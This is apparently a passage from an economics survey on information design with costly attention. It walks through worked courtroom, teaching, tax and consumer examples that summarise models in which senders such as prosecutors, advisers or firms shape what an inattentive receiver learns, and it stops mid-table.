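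Downplaying also depends on commitment. A teacher who has a true statement would rather report it as true, since the student would then answer 1 instead of 0. If she expects him to do this, she treats the lesson as full disclosure and goes back to her shortcut. Separating exaggeration is safer than downplaying in this respect. As long as "true" and "false" are the only labels, a teacher who has an uncertain statement prefers to call it true, because an answer of 0.5 is closer to 0 than −1 is.

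### Counting the receiver's effort

As with the summary of middling and serious cases, withholding information can't make the receiver better off once her effort is counted. A teacher who cared about the student's effort as much as the student does would therefore disclose everything, regardless of the number of states.

At κ = 0.7, downplaying reduces the loss from wrong answers by 0.132 but increases the cost of her effort by 0.205, so her total cost rises from 0.378 to 0.451. For κ between 1.5 and 2, her total cost under the teacher's best report is 0.667, the same as with no lesson, because the cost of her effort cancels the entire gain from better answers.

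The teacher may prefer to withhold information even if he gives some weight to the receiver's effort. At κ = 0.7, he prefers his downplayed report to full disclosure as long as he gives her effort less than about 64% of the weight she gives it. This threshold falls as she finds it harder to pay attention, to 50% at κ = 1 and 29% at κ = 1.75.

Whether it is reasonable to discount the receiver's effort depends on who benefits from the decision. A patient makes the effort to understand a diagnosis and also lives with the treatment. A doctor who withholds details to make her concentrate overrides the patient's judgement of how much thought the choice deserves. Lipnowski and colleagues list "paternalistic information design" among their keywords. The case for withholding is stronger if a wrong decision mainly hurts somebody else. For example, an innocent defendant who goes to prison suffers much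 more than a judge who gets tired reading a file.

### Keeping evidence from a jury

Common-law courts sometimes keep true and relevant evidence from juries in the hope of more accurate verdicts. Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Jeremy Bentham attacked such exclusions in 1827. The usual defence is that jurors draw the wrong conclusions from certain kinds of evidence. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) offers an explanation that works even if jurors reason perfectly well, as long as they find evidence tiring to evaluate.

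In this model, the sender is a judge and the receiver is a single juror. The judge decides which items of evidence the juror may see, and the juror decides which of those to evaluate. Both know in advance how informative each item tends to be and how much effort it takes to evaluate. In the main example, the juror decides whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour. She thinks all speeds from 0 to 100 are equally likely, and she loses 100 if her verdict is wrong. The first item of evidence shows whether the speed was between 0 and 20, and the second shows whether it was between 10 and 50.

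| Evidence the juror evaluates | Wrong verdicts | Effort | Juror's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| First item | 30% | 5 | 35 |
| Second item | 10% | 35 | 45 |
| Both | 0% | 40 | 40 |

If the judge admits both items, the receiver evaluates only the first and gets 30% of verdicts wrong. If the judge excludes the first, the second becomes worth evaluating, and she gets 10% wrong. Her total cost rises from 35 to 45, so this judge, like the teacher, improves the receiver's decisions but leaves her worse off.

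Lester and colleagues treat the juror's effort as negligible to society compared with the importance of a correct verdict to the people in the case and to public trust in the courts. The example works with a weaker assumption. Excluding the first item prevents a wrong verdict in one case in five and adds 30 to the juror's effort, so it is worthwhile if society loses more than 1.5 times as much as she does from a wrong verdict. If twelve jurors each made the same extra effort, the multiple would be 18, which seems reasonable for a murder trial but less so for a dispute over minor car damage.

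Excluding evidence can help here even with only two states, because the receiver has to evaluate each item completely or not at all. In the courtroom example, with a 0.3 prior of guilt, suppose the DNA test that matches a third of the guilty costs the judge 0.02 to understand, and a long forensic report that settles the question costs her 0.25. With both available, she reads only the DNA result, for a net payoff of 0.78, and is right 80% of the time. Without the DNA result, she reads the report, for a net payoff of 0.75, and is always right. The two-state theorem rules out a benefit from exclusion only for a receiver who can read any part of the evidence at a cost that depends on how much she learns.

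Better evidence can also lead to worse verdicts. If the first item in the speeding case shows only whether the car was going slower than 10, it is such a poor guide that the juror also evaluates the second item, for a total cost of 40, and is always right. If the first item is improved so that it also shows whether the speed was between 10 and 20, she again uses it alone and is wrong 30% of the time. The judge then does best to exclude the improved item, which still leaves 10% of verdicts wrong. By the same logic, a judge may need to exclude more evidence from a more capable juror, because such a juror is more easily satisfied with the easy item.

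The items in the original speeding case are substitutes, meaning each is less useful to someone who has already seen the other. Lester and colleagues give the example of a toll record and a parking ticket that both place a defendant's car in New York City. Other items are complements. A ballistics report that matches a bullet to a gun is little use without a record of who owned the gun. Removing one complement makes the juror less willing to study the rest. So if all the evidence in a case is complementary, and evaluating one item doesn't make the others harder to evaluate, excluding any of it cannot improve the verdict.

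Lester and colleagues use this to explain why exclusion for unfair prejudice exists only in common-law systems, where the two sides present competing cases. The items of evidence within one side's story tend to be complements, but a juror may treat the two stories as substitutes and study only the easier one. The model also fits the wide discretion that Rule 403 gives the judge, because whether to exclude an item depends on everything else in the case, and a fixed rule about one kind of evidence would often give the wrong result.

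Jurors' effort may not be the real reason for the rule. Lester and colleagues don't claim that jurors are fully rational, and a judge who feared that they would misread the evidence would also want discretion. The two explanations differ when a case has only one item of evidence. A judge who thinks jurors will misread a past conviction may want to exclude it even then. In the model of costly attention, the judge should always admit it, because the jurors have no better evidence to turn to.

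## A self-interested sender and a receiver who can ignore part of the evidence

A prosecutor who only wants convictions may face a judge who skips parts of his file. Wei (2021), in *Persuasion under costly learning*, studies this case with two states and two actions. As in the case of the well-meaning teacher, the receiver can ignore part of the evidence, and her cost depends only on what she learns about the state, but this sender wants the same action in every state. The receiver can learn only what the sender's data contain, whereas in Matysková and Montes (2021), *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, she can also acquire information elsewhere at a cost.

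### A ceiling on the evidence of guilt

The signal that is best for the prosecutor when attention is free fails here too. Jain and Whitmeyer (2020), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, note that the receiver does no better with this signal, or any garbling of it, than by rejecting outright, so she ignores it if attention has any positive cost. The prosecutor again has to use a signal that can raise the judge's probability of guilt above 0.5.

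The courtroom example shows how much the sender has to give the receiver. The calculation below uses an entropy cost of λ per nat, and its numbers are worked out for this example rather than taken from Wei.

Suppose the prosecutor's signal either proves innocence or raises the probability of guilt to h. The judge can ignore some of this information but can't add to it, so her beliefs about guilt can take any values between 0 and h that average to the prior of 0.3. Within these limits, she chooses how closely to look for signs of innocence. Unless h is higher than the belief at which she would convict if she had the full facts, her belief is exactly h when she convicts and some low value m when she acquits.

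Her payoff at a posterior μ, leaving out a constant, is max(μ, 1 − μ) + λH(μ). Her best m is the point where a straight line from the graph at h just touches the curve on the left:

h + λH(h) = 1 − m + λH(m) + (h − m)[λ ln((1 − m)/m) − 1].

Collecting the entropy terms on one side gives

λ · KL(h‖m) = 2h − 1.

The right side is her gain from convicting instead of acquitting when her belief is h. The larger this gain, the further apart she is willing to move her two posteriors. If m is 0.3 or more, she doesn't read. Otherwise, the conviction rate is (0.3 − m)/(h − m).

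At λ = 0.2 and h = 0.6, the divergence has to equal 1, which makes m about 0.064 and the conviction rate 44%, very close to the best the prosecutor can do. With a ceiling of 0.52, the judge reads so little that she convicts only 25% of defendants, and if the ceiling is below about 0.51, she doesn't open the file. With a ceiling of 0.9, she reads closely, but so few defendants produce evidence that strong that the rate is only 33%.

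With a ceiling of 0.6, the prosecutor sends g for all 30 guilty defendants and 20 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge overlooks about 12% of the g messages, so she convicts 44 defendants instead of 50.

| λ | Best ceiling, h | Convictions | Convictions with the full facts | Right verdicts | Judge's payoff after reading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 60% | 30% | 70% | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 50% | 30% | 76% | 0.743 |
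| 0.2 | 0.60 | 44% | 30% | 79% | 0.751 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 28% | 24% | 80% | 0.734 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 15% | 14% | 76% | 0.711 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 7% | 7% | 73% | 0.702 |
| 1.18 or more | any | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0.700 |

The pattern matches Wei's results in the last chapter of his doctoral dissertation, *Essays in Dynamic Games and Information Economics*. The sender distorts the evidence less than he would if learning were free, but the receiver still learns less than she would from full disclosure. The sender is always worse off when the receiver is less attentive.

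Wei finds that a higher attention cost can raise or lower the amount the receiver learns, because it makes her less willing to learn but also leads the sender to provide better evidence. In the courtroom example, the second effect is larger only at very low costs, and only slightly. The judge learns 0.195 nats with no attention cost, 0.196 at λ = 0.02 and 0.180 at λ = 0.2.

### Why he never hands over the full facts

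As long as the judge reads at all, the prosecutor always does better with a ceiling than with full disclosure. Under full disclosure with λ = 0.2, she reads until her probability of guilt is either 0.007 or 0.993. If he lowers the ceiling to 0.9, the lower probability rises only to 0.008. She looks almost as hard for evidence of innocence as before but convicts on weaker evidence, so the conviction rate rises from 30% to 33%.

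The same thing happens at any λ below 1.18. With the full facts, the judge chooses her own high posterior, so lowering it slightly barely reduces her payoff and hardly changes the rest of her plan. The prosecutor gains convictions in proportion to the reduction. He should keep lowering the ceiling on her posterior until the loss of her attention cancels this gain.

Bloedel and Segal reach a different conclusion when the receiver has to decode the sender's messages. In their version of the courtroom, the prosecutor reveals everything once λ reaches about 0.41. A judge who has to decode the messages also spends effort processing the random choice of which innocent defendants produce g, so weak evidence discourages her more. At λ = 0.2, the prosecutor has to raise the posterior after g to 0.75 and gets 35% convictions, compared with 0.60 and 44% here. The right model depends on whether the judge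 is working through a body of data or trying to understand what the prosecutor has written.

A prosecutor who misjudges λ doesn't lose much, provided the judge still finds the file worth reading. If he thinks λ is 0.1 when it is really 0.2, he sets the ceiling at 0.56 and wins 42% of cases instead of 44%. The teacher's best report was much more sensitive to this kind of error, because the student's attention was all or nothing. An estimate very close to zero is much worse for the prosecutor, because he then sets the ceiling below the roughly 0.51 that a judge with a λ of 0.2 needs before she opens the file.

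### Why her payoff rises and then falls

The judge's payoff after reading costs is

0.70 + λ · KL(0.3‖m),

so she gains whenever she reads. As in Bloedel and Segal's model, a moderate cost leaves her better off than free reading, because the prosecutor has to give her stronger evidence.

By λ = 0.2 her verdicts are right 79% of the time, up from 70%, and the effort of reading takes only about 0.04 off her payoff. Her payoff peaks at a λ of about 0.22. After that, the evidence still gets stronger, but her accuracy improves only slightly, and the growing effort of reading outweighs the gain. At λ = 0.5 she is right 80% of the time, but the effort takes 0.06 off her payoff. At still higher values of λ, she reads so little that her accuracy falls as well.

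The judge benefits from the prosecutor's belief about λ, not from the effort itself. If he thought λ was 0.2 but she could read for free, she would get the same file, overlook nothing and be right 80% of the time, for a payoff of 0.80. A judge can therefore gain from a reputation for impatience. She would gain more from a rule that forced him to disclose all the facts, which at λ = 0.2 would give her a payoff of 0.88 after reading costs.

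### When attention means seeing the message at all

Wei's receiver can choose exactly which parts of the evidence to take in. In Dall'Ara's model, first posted in 2024 and revised in 2026, the receiver chooses only an effort e, which is the probability that she sees the sender's message. She understands the message perfectly if she sees it and acts on her prior otherwise.

The cost of this effort doesn't depend on how much information the message contains. Dall'Ara gives the example of somebody searching a news feed for current affairs. If the feed contains only friends' updates and advertisements, the search is tiring and she learns nothing. In Wei's model, reading an uninformative file costs the receiver nothing, because her cost depends only on how much she learns. Effort in Dall'Ara's model can also represent a subscription fee or time spent watching television.

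Suppose that the judge must pay a fixed fee f to open the file, and that the prosecutor knows f. His best signal still either proves innocence or sends a message g that raises the probability of guilt to h. Message g occurs with probability 0.3/h, so the file is worth (0.3/h)(2h − 1) = 0.6 − 0.3/h to her. He sets h so that this value equals f, which gives a conviction rate of 0.6 − f. With a fee of 0.05, for example, h is 0.545 and he wins 55% of cases.

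The judge's payoff after the fee is 0.70, whatever the fee. As the fee rises, the prosecutor gives her better evidence, but only enough to cover the fee. In Wei's model she does better because she can choose to read only part of the file. The prosecutor therefore has to make even the last bit of her attention worthwhile, and she keeps the gain on the rest.

The judge gains again when only she knows the fee. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. If the prosecutor provides evidence just informative enough to be worth reading at the lower fee, she reads it half the time and he wins 27.5% of cases on average. If he makes it informative enough for the higher fee, she always reads it and he wins 45%. He therefore chooses the more informative evidence, and a judge with the lower fee gets a payoff of 0.80.

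In Dall'Ara's full model, only the receiver knows how costly she finds attention and what her outside option is, meaning how good the state has to be before she wants to act. The sender knows only how likely each combination of the two is.

### Why he hides differences among the best cases

Dall'Ara's state can take any value between 0 and 1, so the state in the courtroom example is now θ, the seriousness of the defendant's conduct, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A judge with a standard of c gets θ − c if she convicts and 0 if she acquits, so she convicts when her expected value of θ exceeds c. The prosecutor wants a conviction but doesn't know her standard. Standards are most common near 0.5 and become steadily rarer towards 0 and 1.

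A judge with a very low or very high standard gains little from reading the file, because she is already fairly sure of her verdict. Judges with standards near 0.5, the average seriousness, gain the most. If reading costs 0.02 and the file contains the full facts, judges with standards between 0.2 and 0.8 read it, and the others convict or acquit on their prior.

The prosecutor's best signal reveals the value of θ when it is below about 0.26 and sends a single message, "serious", for all higher values. The average θ among cases with this message is 0.63. With this signal, the overall conviction rate is about 53%, compared with 50% if he reveals everything or nothing.

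To see why he lumps the serious cases together, suppose he split them into a lower half, with an average θ of 0.44, and an upper half, with an average of 0.81. In the upper half he would win over the few judges with standards between 0.63 and 0.81, but in the lower half he would lose those with standards between 0.44 and 0.63, who are much more common. Even if every judge read the file, the split would reduce the conviction rate in these cases from 72% to 66%.

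At the other end, he loses little by identifying cases where the conduct has a θ below 0.26, because few judges would convict in them. Taking these cases out of the "serious" group also makes the "serious" message more convincing.

Dall'Ara calls this kind of signal an upper censorship and proves that one is optimal whenever outside options have a single-peaked distribution like this one. The sender wants to spread beliefs out where the share of people persuaded rises at an increasing rate with the expected state, and to bunch them together where it rises at a decreasing rate.

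Earlier work had already found this for receivers whose attention is costless. Dall'Ara shows that it also holds when attention is costly, even though changing the signal then changes who reads it. It holds because information and effort are complements. If the sender makes the signal more useful to a receiver with a given outside option, she puts in more effort, which spreads her beliefs further. Her response helps the sender when he wants her beliefs spread out, and also when he wants them bunched, because making the information less useful makes her less likely to see it.

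The prosecutor loses some readers by hiding the differences. Only judges with standards between 0.2 and 0.60 read the censored file, so those between 0.60 and 0.80 acquit without reading it. But a judge with a standard of 0.5 now convicts 74% of the time instead of 50%, and there are many more judges like her than judges who stop reading.

A small reading cost makes him reveal slightly more. If reading were free, he would report θ exactly only up to a cutoff of 0.227. The cutoff rises to 0.241 at a cost of 0.01 and to 0.256 at a cost of 0.02. Dall'Ara proves that small attention costs always have this effect when the peak is strict and the cost of effort is linear and known, and notes that Wei's model has the same property. The extra detail makes the "serious" message stronger, so some strict judges whom the cost would have deterred still read it.

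Dall'Ara shows that a prosecutor facing such varied judges does no better by letting each judge choose from a menu of reports than by offering a single report. A judge picks the report that she gains the most from, and her effort depends only on the size of that gain. For any menu, there is a single report that gives each judge, whatever her standard, the same gain as her best choice from the menu. This report leads to the same effort and the same verdicts as the menu.

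The best signal changes if the sender also values attention for its own sake. Dall'Ara considers a government that controls a news outlet and earns advertising revenue from its audience. When the most common outside option is at least as high as the average state, the government can do best with two broad messages, one for moderately good news and one for very good news, while still reporting bad news exactly. The second message gives sceptical readers a reason to keep reading, which a single "good news" label would not. The government loses some persuasion among less demanding readers but earns more revenue.

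### Two senders and one reader

Jain and Whitmeyer ask whether competition can give the receiver the information that a single sender withholds. Their main example is a doctor choosing between two drugs, each backed by a pharmaceutical company. They quote a 2004 estimate that a doctor would need six hundred hours just to skim one month's research relevant to general practice, so she will ignore most of what the companies publish.

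In a courtroom version, two prosecutors each have a case, and the chief prosecutor can take only one case to trial. Each case is strong with probability 0.3, independently of the other. The chief gets 1 if she picks a strong case and 0 otherwise, and each prosecutor wants her to pick his. She opens one case's file, reads as much of it as she likes, and then decides whether to open the other. She can pick a case without reading its file.

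Jain and Whitmeyer use a quadratic cost. The chief's cost of reading a file is κ times the expected squared change in her probability that the case is strong. In this example, κ = 1.

Suppose first that only one prosecutor has a file to offer, and everyone agrees that the alternative case is strong with probability 0.4. If he gives the chief the whole file, she reads until her probability that his case is strong is either 0.15 or 0.65, and she picks his case 30% of the time. He does better by withholding enough evidence to keep her probability from rising above 0.5, just as a lone sender withholds information in Wei's model. She then reads until her probability is either 0.18 or 0.5, and she picks his case 37% of the time.

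Now suppose both prosecutors offer complete files. One best plan for the chief is to open either file and read until her probability is 0.05 or 0.55, which are equally likely. If it reaches 0.55, she picks that case. If it falls to 0.05, she picks the other case without reading its file, since its probability of 0.3 is higher, so each prosecutor's case has an even chance of being picked.

If the prosecutor whose file the chief opens has set a ceiling of 0.4, she can put the file down and read the rival's to 0.05 or 0.55 instead. She picks the rival's case if it reaches 0.55 and the first prosecutor's otherwise, so the first prosecutor still has an even chance and gains nothing from the ceiling. The chief only wants to know which case is better, and she can learn that equally easily from either file. Jain and Whitmeyer describe information about one sender as a substitute for information about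 the other.

The argument requires that the receiver has no use for a second signal once she has read the first. Jain and Whitmeyer show that both senders can offer full information in equilibrium exactly when κ is above 1/2 and the prior is between 1/(4κ) and 1 − 1/(4κ). At a prior of 0.3, for example, κ has to be at least 0.83. In that equilibrium, the receiver gets the signals she would have designed herself.

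When reading takes less effort than this, the chief may want to look at both files. If the first leaves her undecided, she turns to the second. The prosecutor who supplied the second file then no longer has to worry that she will read the other file instead, so he can gain by setting a ceiling, as a lone sender can.

Full disclosure also fails when reading is free, but for a different reason. If both files are complete, the chief learns the truth about the first case she looks at, and the prosecutor behind it wins only if it is strong, which happens 30% of the time. He could instead leave a tiny doubt when his case is weak. She would then check the other file, find that case weak too 70% of the time, and return to his. This raises his chance of being picked to about 79%. With any positive reading cost, a tiny doubt no longer makes her open the second file, so leaving one doesn't help him.

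Competition makes the receiver's preferred outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. The prosecutors have no strict incentive to disclose everything, since a ceiling would leave their chances unchanged. There is always an equilibrium in which both offer nothing. The chief expects to learn nothing, so she opens neither file and wouldn't notice if one prosecutor put something useful in his. But Jain and Whitmeyer show that in every equilibrium where both senders offer the same two-message signal, the receiver gets the information she would have chosen.

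The silent equilibrium depends on the chief not knowing what is in a file until she opens it. If the prosecutors had to announce their signals in advance, either could break this equilibrium at κ = 1 by offering evidence with a ceiling of 0.31. The chief would read until her probability was 0.21 or 0.31, and she would pick that prosecutor's case 90% of the time. His rival would then want to respond. The full-disclosure equilibrium survives public announcements because a chief who sees one prosecutor hold back can go straight to the other.

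It also holds when the two cases differ somewhat. At κ = 1, it holds if both priors are between 0.25 and 0.75 and are at most 0.25 apart. If the gap is larger, one prosecutor may be so far ahead that he would rather the chief read nothing.

Jain and Whitmeyer point out that a receiver with higher attention costs may get better information from competing senders. In the example, the chief also makes better decisions, but she isn't better off. When reading is free, in one equilibrium each prosecutor spreads her probability that the case is strong evenly between 0 and 0.6. She picks the case with the higher probability, and it is strong 40% of the time, so her payoff is 0.4. At κ = 1, with full disclosure, she picks a strong case 42.5% of the time, but reading costs her 0.0625, so her payoff is 0.3625.

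## When the receiver can investigate on her own, and when the sender makes that harder

A judge who doubts the prosecutor's evidence can call her own expert. In the model of Matysková and Montes, the sender's evidence costs nothing to produce or to read. After seeing his message, the receiver can gather more information about the state before she acts. She can investigate any question she likes, at a cost of λ for each unit of uncertainty she removes. For example, a politician who has read a tobacco company's research can commission her own, and a car buyer can go online after the dealer gives her a quick look at the car.

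In Wei's model, λ was the cost of reading the prosecutor's file, and the prosecutor was worse off when λ rose. Here λ is the cost of investigating beyond the file, and the prosecutor wants it to be as high as possible.

### Why the judge never calls her expert

Matysková and Montes first show that there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver never investigates. To see why, suppose that in the courtroom with λ = 1, the prosecutor uses the signal that would be best if the judge had no other source. Message i proves innocence, and message g leaves the judge with a 0.5 probability of guilt. She is then as unsure as she can be, so she calls her expert and learns until that probability is either 0.27 or 0.73, with equal chance. She convicts only at 0.73, so the conviction rate is 30% instead of 60%.

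The prosecutor could do the expert's work for her by splitting g into two messages, one that moves her belief to 0.27 and one that moves it to 0.73. She has no reason to investigate further after either message. If she had wanted to know more at 0.73, she would have asked her expert, because removing uncertainty in two stages costs the same as removing it in one. The verdicts are the same as before, but she no longer pays the expert, so her payoff rises from 0.77 to 0.84.

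The same replacement works for any signal that would lead the receiver to investigate, so the sender loses nothing by considering only beliefs at which she acts at once.

Once the prosecutor supplies all the evidence, he can improve on what the expert would have found. Of every 100 defendants, 30 end up with a 0.27 probability of guilt, and eight of those 30 are guilty. The prosecutor can move those eight, together with three innocent defendants, to the message that leads to conviction, and the judge will still put the probability of guilt at 0.73 when she sees it. The other message now proves innocence. The judge convicts 41% of defendants, and her payoff rises again, to 0.89.

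The argument depends on the form of the cost. If investigating cost less as the receiver became more certain, giving her the expert's findings might lead her to investigate further. Matysková and Montes construct an example with three actions in which this happens, and the sender does best to leave the receiver with a belief at which she investigates. The argument also requires that the sender can learn for free anything the receiver could learn. If a prosecutor had to pay for evidence, he might prefer to let the judge investigate at her own expense.

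### Finding the sender's best signal

For an entropy cost, there is a simple test of whether the receiver acts at once. She takes action a without investigating at belief μ if, for every other action b,

the sum over states ω of μ(ω) · exp([U(b, ω) − U(a, ω)]/λ) is at most 1,

where U is her payoff. For a judge considering conviction, the only other action is acquittal, which is worth 1 less if the defendant is guilty and 1 more if the defendant is innocent. The condition becomes

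μ · exp(−1/λ) + (1 − μ) · exp(1/λ) ≤ 1,

which holds when μ is at least 1/(1 + exp(−1/λ)). By symmetry, she acquits at once when μ is at most 1/(1 + exp(1/λ)). At λ = 1, these limits are 0.73 and 0.27.

The condition is linear in the belief, so the set of beliefs at which she takes a given action at once has flat sides and a finite number of corners. The sender needs to consider only the corners. She takes the same action everywhere in the set, so his payoff is linear there, and he can replace any belief inside it with corners that average to that belief. This gives Matysková and Montes a procedure for solving the game:

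1. List the corners of the set for each action.
2. Find every group of corners that can average to the prior, using no more corners than there are states.
3. Use Bayes' rule to work out how often each corner in a group must occur.
4. Choose the group that gives the sender the highest payoff.

In the courtroom at λ = 1, the corners are 0, 0.27, 0.73 and 1. Four pairs of corners can average to the prior of 0.3. The judge convicts 41% of the time with 0 and 0.73, 30% with 0 and 1, 7% with 0.27 and 0.73, and 4% with 0.27 and 1, so the prosecutor chooses 0 and 0.73.

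With two states, the sender could find the answer by concavification. With three or more, concavification would first require him to work out what the receiver would learn at each of the infinitely many beliefs where she investigates. Using the corners avoids this step. The procedure also solves ordinary persuasion problems, which are the limit as λ grows.

### The effect of the threat in the courtroom

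The prosecutor's best signal always either proves innocence or takes the judge to 1/(1 + exp(−1/λ)), the lowest belief at which she convicts without investigating. His conviction rate is therefore

0.3 · (1 + exp(−1/λ)).

This total includes all the guilty defendants, and the rest, 0.3 · exp(−1/λ), are innocent. Wrongful convictions are the judge's only mistakes, so her payoff is 1 − 0.3 · exp(−1/λ).

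| λ | Belief at which she convicts at once | Convictions | Judge's payoff | Judge's payoff with her expert but no prosecutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 30% | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 34% | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 41% | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 48% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| No expert available | 0.50 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At λ = 1, the judge gains almost nothing from an expert alone and nothing from a prosecutor alone. When she has both, her payoff is 0.89, although she never calls the expert.

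The threat works even when λ is above about 1.18, where a judge with no evidence finds the expert too expensive and acquits everyone without investigating. If the prosecutor's evidence left her probability of guilt at 0.5, she would be indifferent between the two verdicts, and some investigation would be worthwhile however high λ is. Weak evidence of guilt would therefore make her call the expert, so the prosecutor has to provide stronger evidence.

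The prosecutor has to know roughly what λ is. If he thinks it is 1 when it is 0.5, he raises the judge's belief in guilt only to 0.73, and she calls her expert. She then convicts 33% of defendants instead of the 34% he could have had. The opposite mistake lowers his conviction rate more. If he thinks λ is 0.5 when it is 1, he gives her stronger evidence than she needs and wins 34% of cases instead of 41%.

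The pattern does not depend on entropy. If investigating instead costs κ times the expected squared change in her probability of guilt, she convicts without investigating when that probability is at least 0.5 + 1/(2κ). So when κ is 1 or less, the prosecutor has to prove guilt outright.

### When cheaper investigation helps the receiver

Matysková and Montes show that the sender is never worse off when the receiver's information becomes more costly. If the receiver would act on a belief without investigating, she would still do so when investigating costs more, because acting at once still costs nothing. The sender can therefore use every belief he could use before, and possibly new ones.

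The general result is weaker for the receiver. With two states and two actions, lowering her information cost λ never makes her worse off, provided that the sender gains from persuasion and a condition ruling out certain ties holds. If he agrees with her about the right action in each state, he tells her everything, whatever λ is. If he wants the same action in both states, as the prosecutor does, a lower λ forces him to provide stronger evidence. The requirement that he gain from persuasion excludes a sender who wants the opposite of what she wants in each state. Such a sender tells her nothing, because anything she learned would lead her away from the action he prefers.

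When the receiver has more actions to choose from, she can be worse off if information is easier to get. Matysková and Montes give an example with a cautious sender and an extreme receiver, whom we can think of as an adviser and a minister. The minister can raise or cut a tax by one or two points, or leave it alone. The tax is equally likely to need raising or cutting. The minister thinks the ideal change is two points in the right direction, and her adviser thinks it is one. Each loses the square of the gap between the actual change and their ideal one.

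If the adviser reveals the right direction, the minister changes the tax by two points and the adviser loses 1. If he reveals nothing, she leaves the tax unchanged and he also loses 1. He wants to give her enough evidence to change it by one point but not enough to change it by two. If she can't investigate, she changes it by one point when she is between 62.5% and 87.5% sure of the direction. His best evidence therefore leaves her 87.5% sure.

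At 87.5%, however, she is indifferent between one point and two, so even a little more information would be useful to her. If she can buy some, the adviser has to keep her further from indifference, which he does by telling her less.

| λ | How sure the adviser makes her | Minister's loss | Adviser's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation impossible | 87.5% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 84% | 2.25 | 0.62 |
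| 10 | 83% | 2.38 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 79% | 2.67 | 0.83 |
| Below 6 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

A minister with a λ of 6 would be better off with no means of investigating, and so would her adviser. She spends nothing on information in any row, so the increase in her loss comes entirely from worse evidence. Just below 6, there is no longer any belief at which she would change the tax by one point without investigating first. If she investigated, she would learn enough to change it by two points, so the adviser can't prevent a large change. He reveals the right direction so that she at least doesn't get it wrong.

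In both examples, the sender has to avoid beliefs at which the receiver is undecided between two actions. The prosecutor wants the judge's belief to be just above such a point, so he makes her more certain, whereas the adviser wants the minister's belief to be just below one, so he makes her less certain.

If the minister wanted a change of one point and the adviser wanted two, she would never make the larger change, whatever she learned. He would then reveal the right direction at every λ.

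### A test with a fixed fee

The judge's expert can answer any question with any precision, which is a strong assumption. *Testing, Disclosure and Approval* (Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier, 2020) instead studies a receiver who can pay a fixed fee for one test of fixed accuracy after seeing the sender's evidence. Matysková and Montes describe this model, work through a similar example, and note that the receiver may then prefer a worse technology even with two states and two actions.

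Suppose the judge can pay a fee f for a test that is right 80% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. She convicts without testing if the probability she assigns to guilt is at least 0.8 − f, and acquits without testing if it is below 0.2 + f. In between, she buys the test and follows the result. At the courtroom prior of 0.3, the prosecutor's best signals are as follows.

| Fee | Beliefs the prosecutor produces | Does she test? | Convictions | Judge's payoff |
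|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 and 0.80 | At 0.20 | 43.3% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 and 0.75 | At 0.25 | 41.5% | 0.75 |
| 0.07 | 0 and 0.73 | No | 41.1% | 0.89 |
| 0.10 | 0 and 0.70 | No | 42.9% | 0.87 |
| 0.20 | 0 and 0.60 | No | 50.0% | 0.80 |
| 0.30 or more | 0 and 0.50 | No | 60.0% | 0.70 |

When the fee is low, the prosecutor wants the judge to use the test. At a fee of 0.05, for example, she buys the test if his evidence leaves her belief at 0.25, and an incriminating result raises it to 0.57. She then convicts because she has no second test to buy, whereas with a flexible expert she would have kept asking questions. If his evidence alone had raised her belief to 0.57, she would have tested before deciding, since she convicts without testing only if her belief is at least 0.75. He can therefore win some convictions on weaker evidence by letting her finish the investigation herself.

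When the fee reaches about 0.064, the prosecutor switches to evidence strong enough that the receiver doesn't need the test, and her payoff jumps from 0.74 to 0.89. So she would rather face a fee of 0.07 than have the test for free. The prosecutor's conviction rate also falls and then rises as the fee increases, so the rule that he never loses when information becomes more expensive fails here too.

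### When the firm sets the cost of learning

A prosecutor who could both design the evidence and set the price of the judge's flexible expert would set that price as high as he could. In *Strategic Obfuscation*, Linhares and Monte (2025) study a less powerful firm, which cannot design evidence and chooses only λ, the consumer's cost of learning whether its product is good or bad. At λ = 0 she learns the truth, and when λ is high enough she decides based on her prior.

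The firm might lower λ with a free sample or a trial period. It might raise λ with legal jargon, or by adding irrelevant material, as lawyers sometimes do when they have to disclose evidence. Raising λ makes everything harder to learn in the same proportion, whereas Bloedel's online shop distracted its customers with detail about particular products. Shuo Xu also studies this kind of influence in *Persuasion through information cost design* (2025).

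The firm chooses λ before it knows whether the product suits the consumer, so she can't infer anything about that from its choice. Linhares and Monte give the example of an online T-shirt seller who knows that 30% of people like the shirts but not whether a particular visitor will. If the firm did know, small print would look suspicious. Linhares and Monte contrast their model with De Clippel and Rozen's, in which people draw that inference.

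Suppose a good product gives the consumer B and a bad one costs her C, so that she is willing to buy when the probability that it is good reaches C/(B + C). Linhares and Monte show that a firm that always wants a sale then does one of three things:

- If her prior is above this threshold, the firm makes learning so costly that she doesn't try. She would buy anyway, and information could only put her off.
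- If her prior is below the threshold and the threshold is below one half, the firm chooses an intermediate λ. Linhares and Monte call her a skeptical consumer, because even moderate optimism would be enough for her to buy and she has less than that.
- If her prior is below the threshold and the threshold is one half or more, the firm sets λ to zero.

In the original courtroom example, the judge convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and her prior is 0.3. If the prosecutor can only choose how hard it is to learn from the complete file, he chooses full transparency, because his conviction rate falls as λ rises. If her prior were 0.6, he would make the file so hard to learn from that she would learn nothing and convict every defendant.

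### Why a little confusion can raise sales

Suppose a skeptical consumer believes with probability 0.3 that a product is good. She gains 2 from buying a good product and loses 1 from buying a bad one, so her threshold for buying is a belief of one third. With an entropy cost, her purchases depend on λ as follows.

| λ | Share of good products she buys | Share of bad products she buys | Sales overall | Her payoff after learning costs |
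|---|---|---|---|---|
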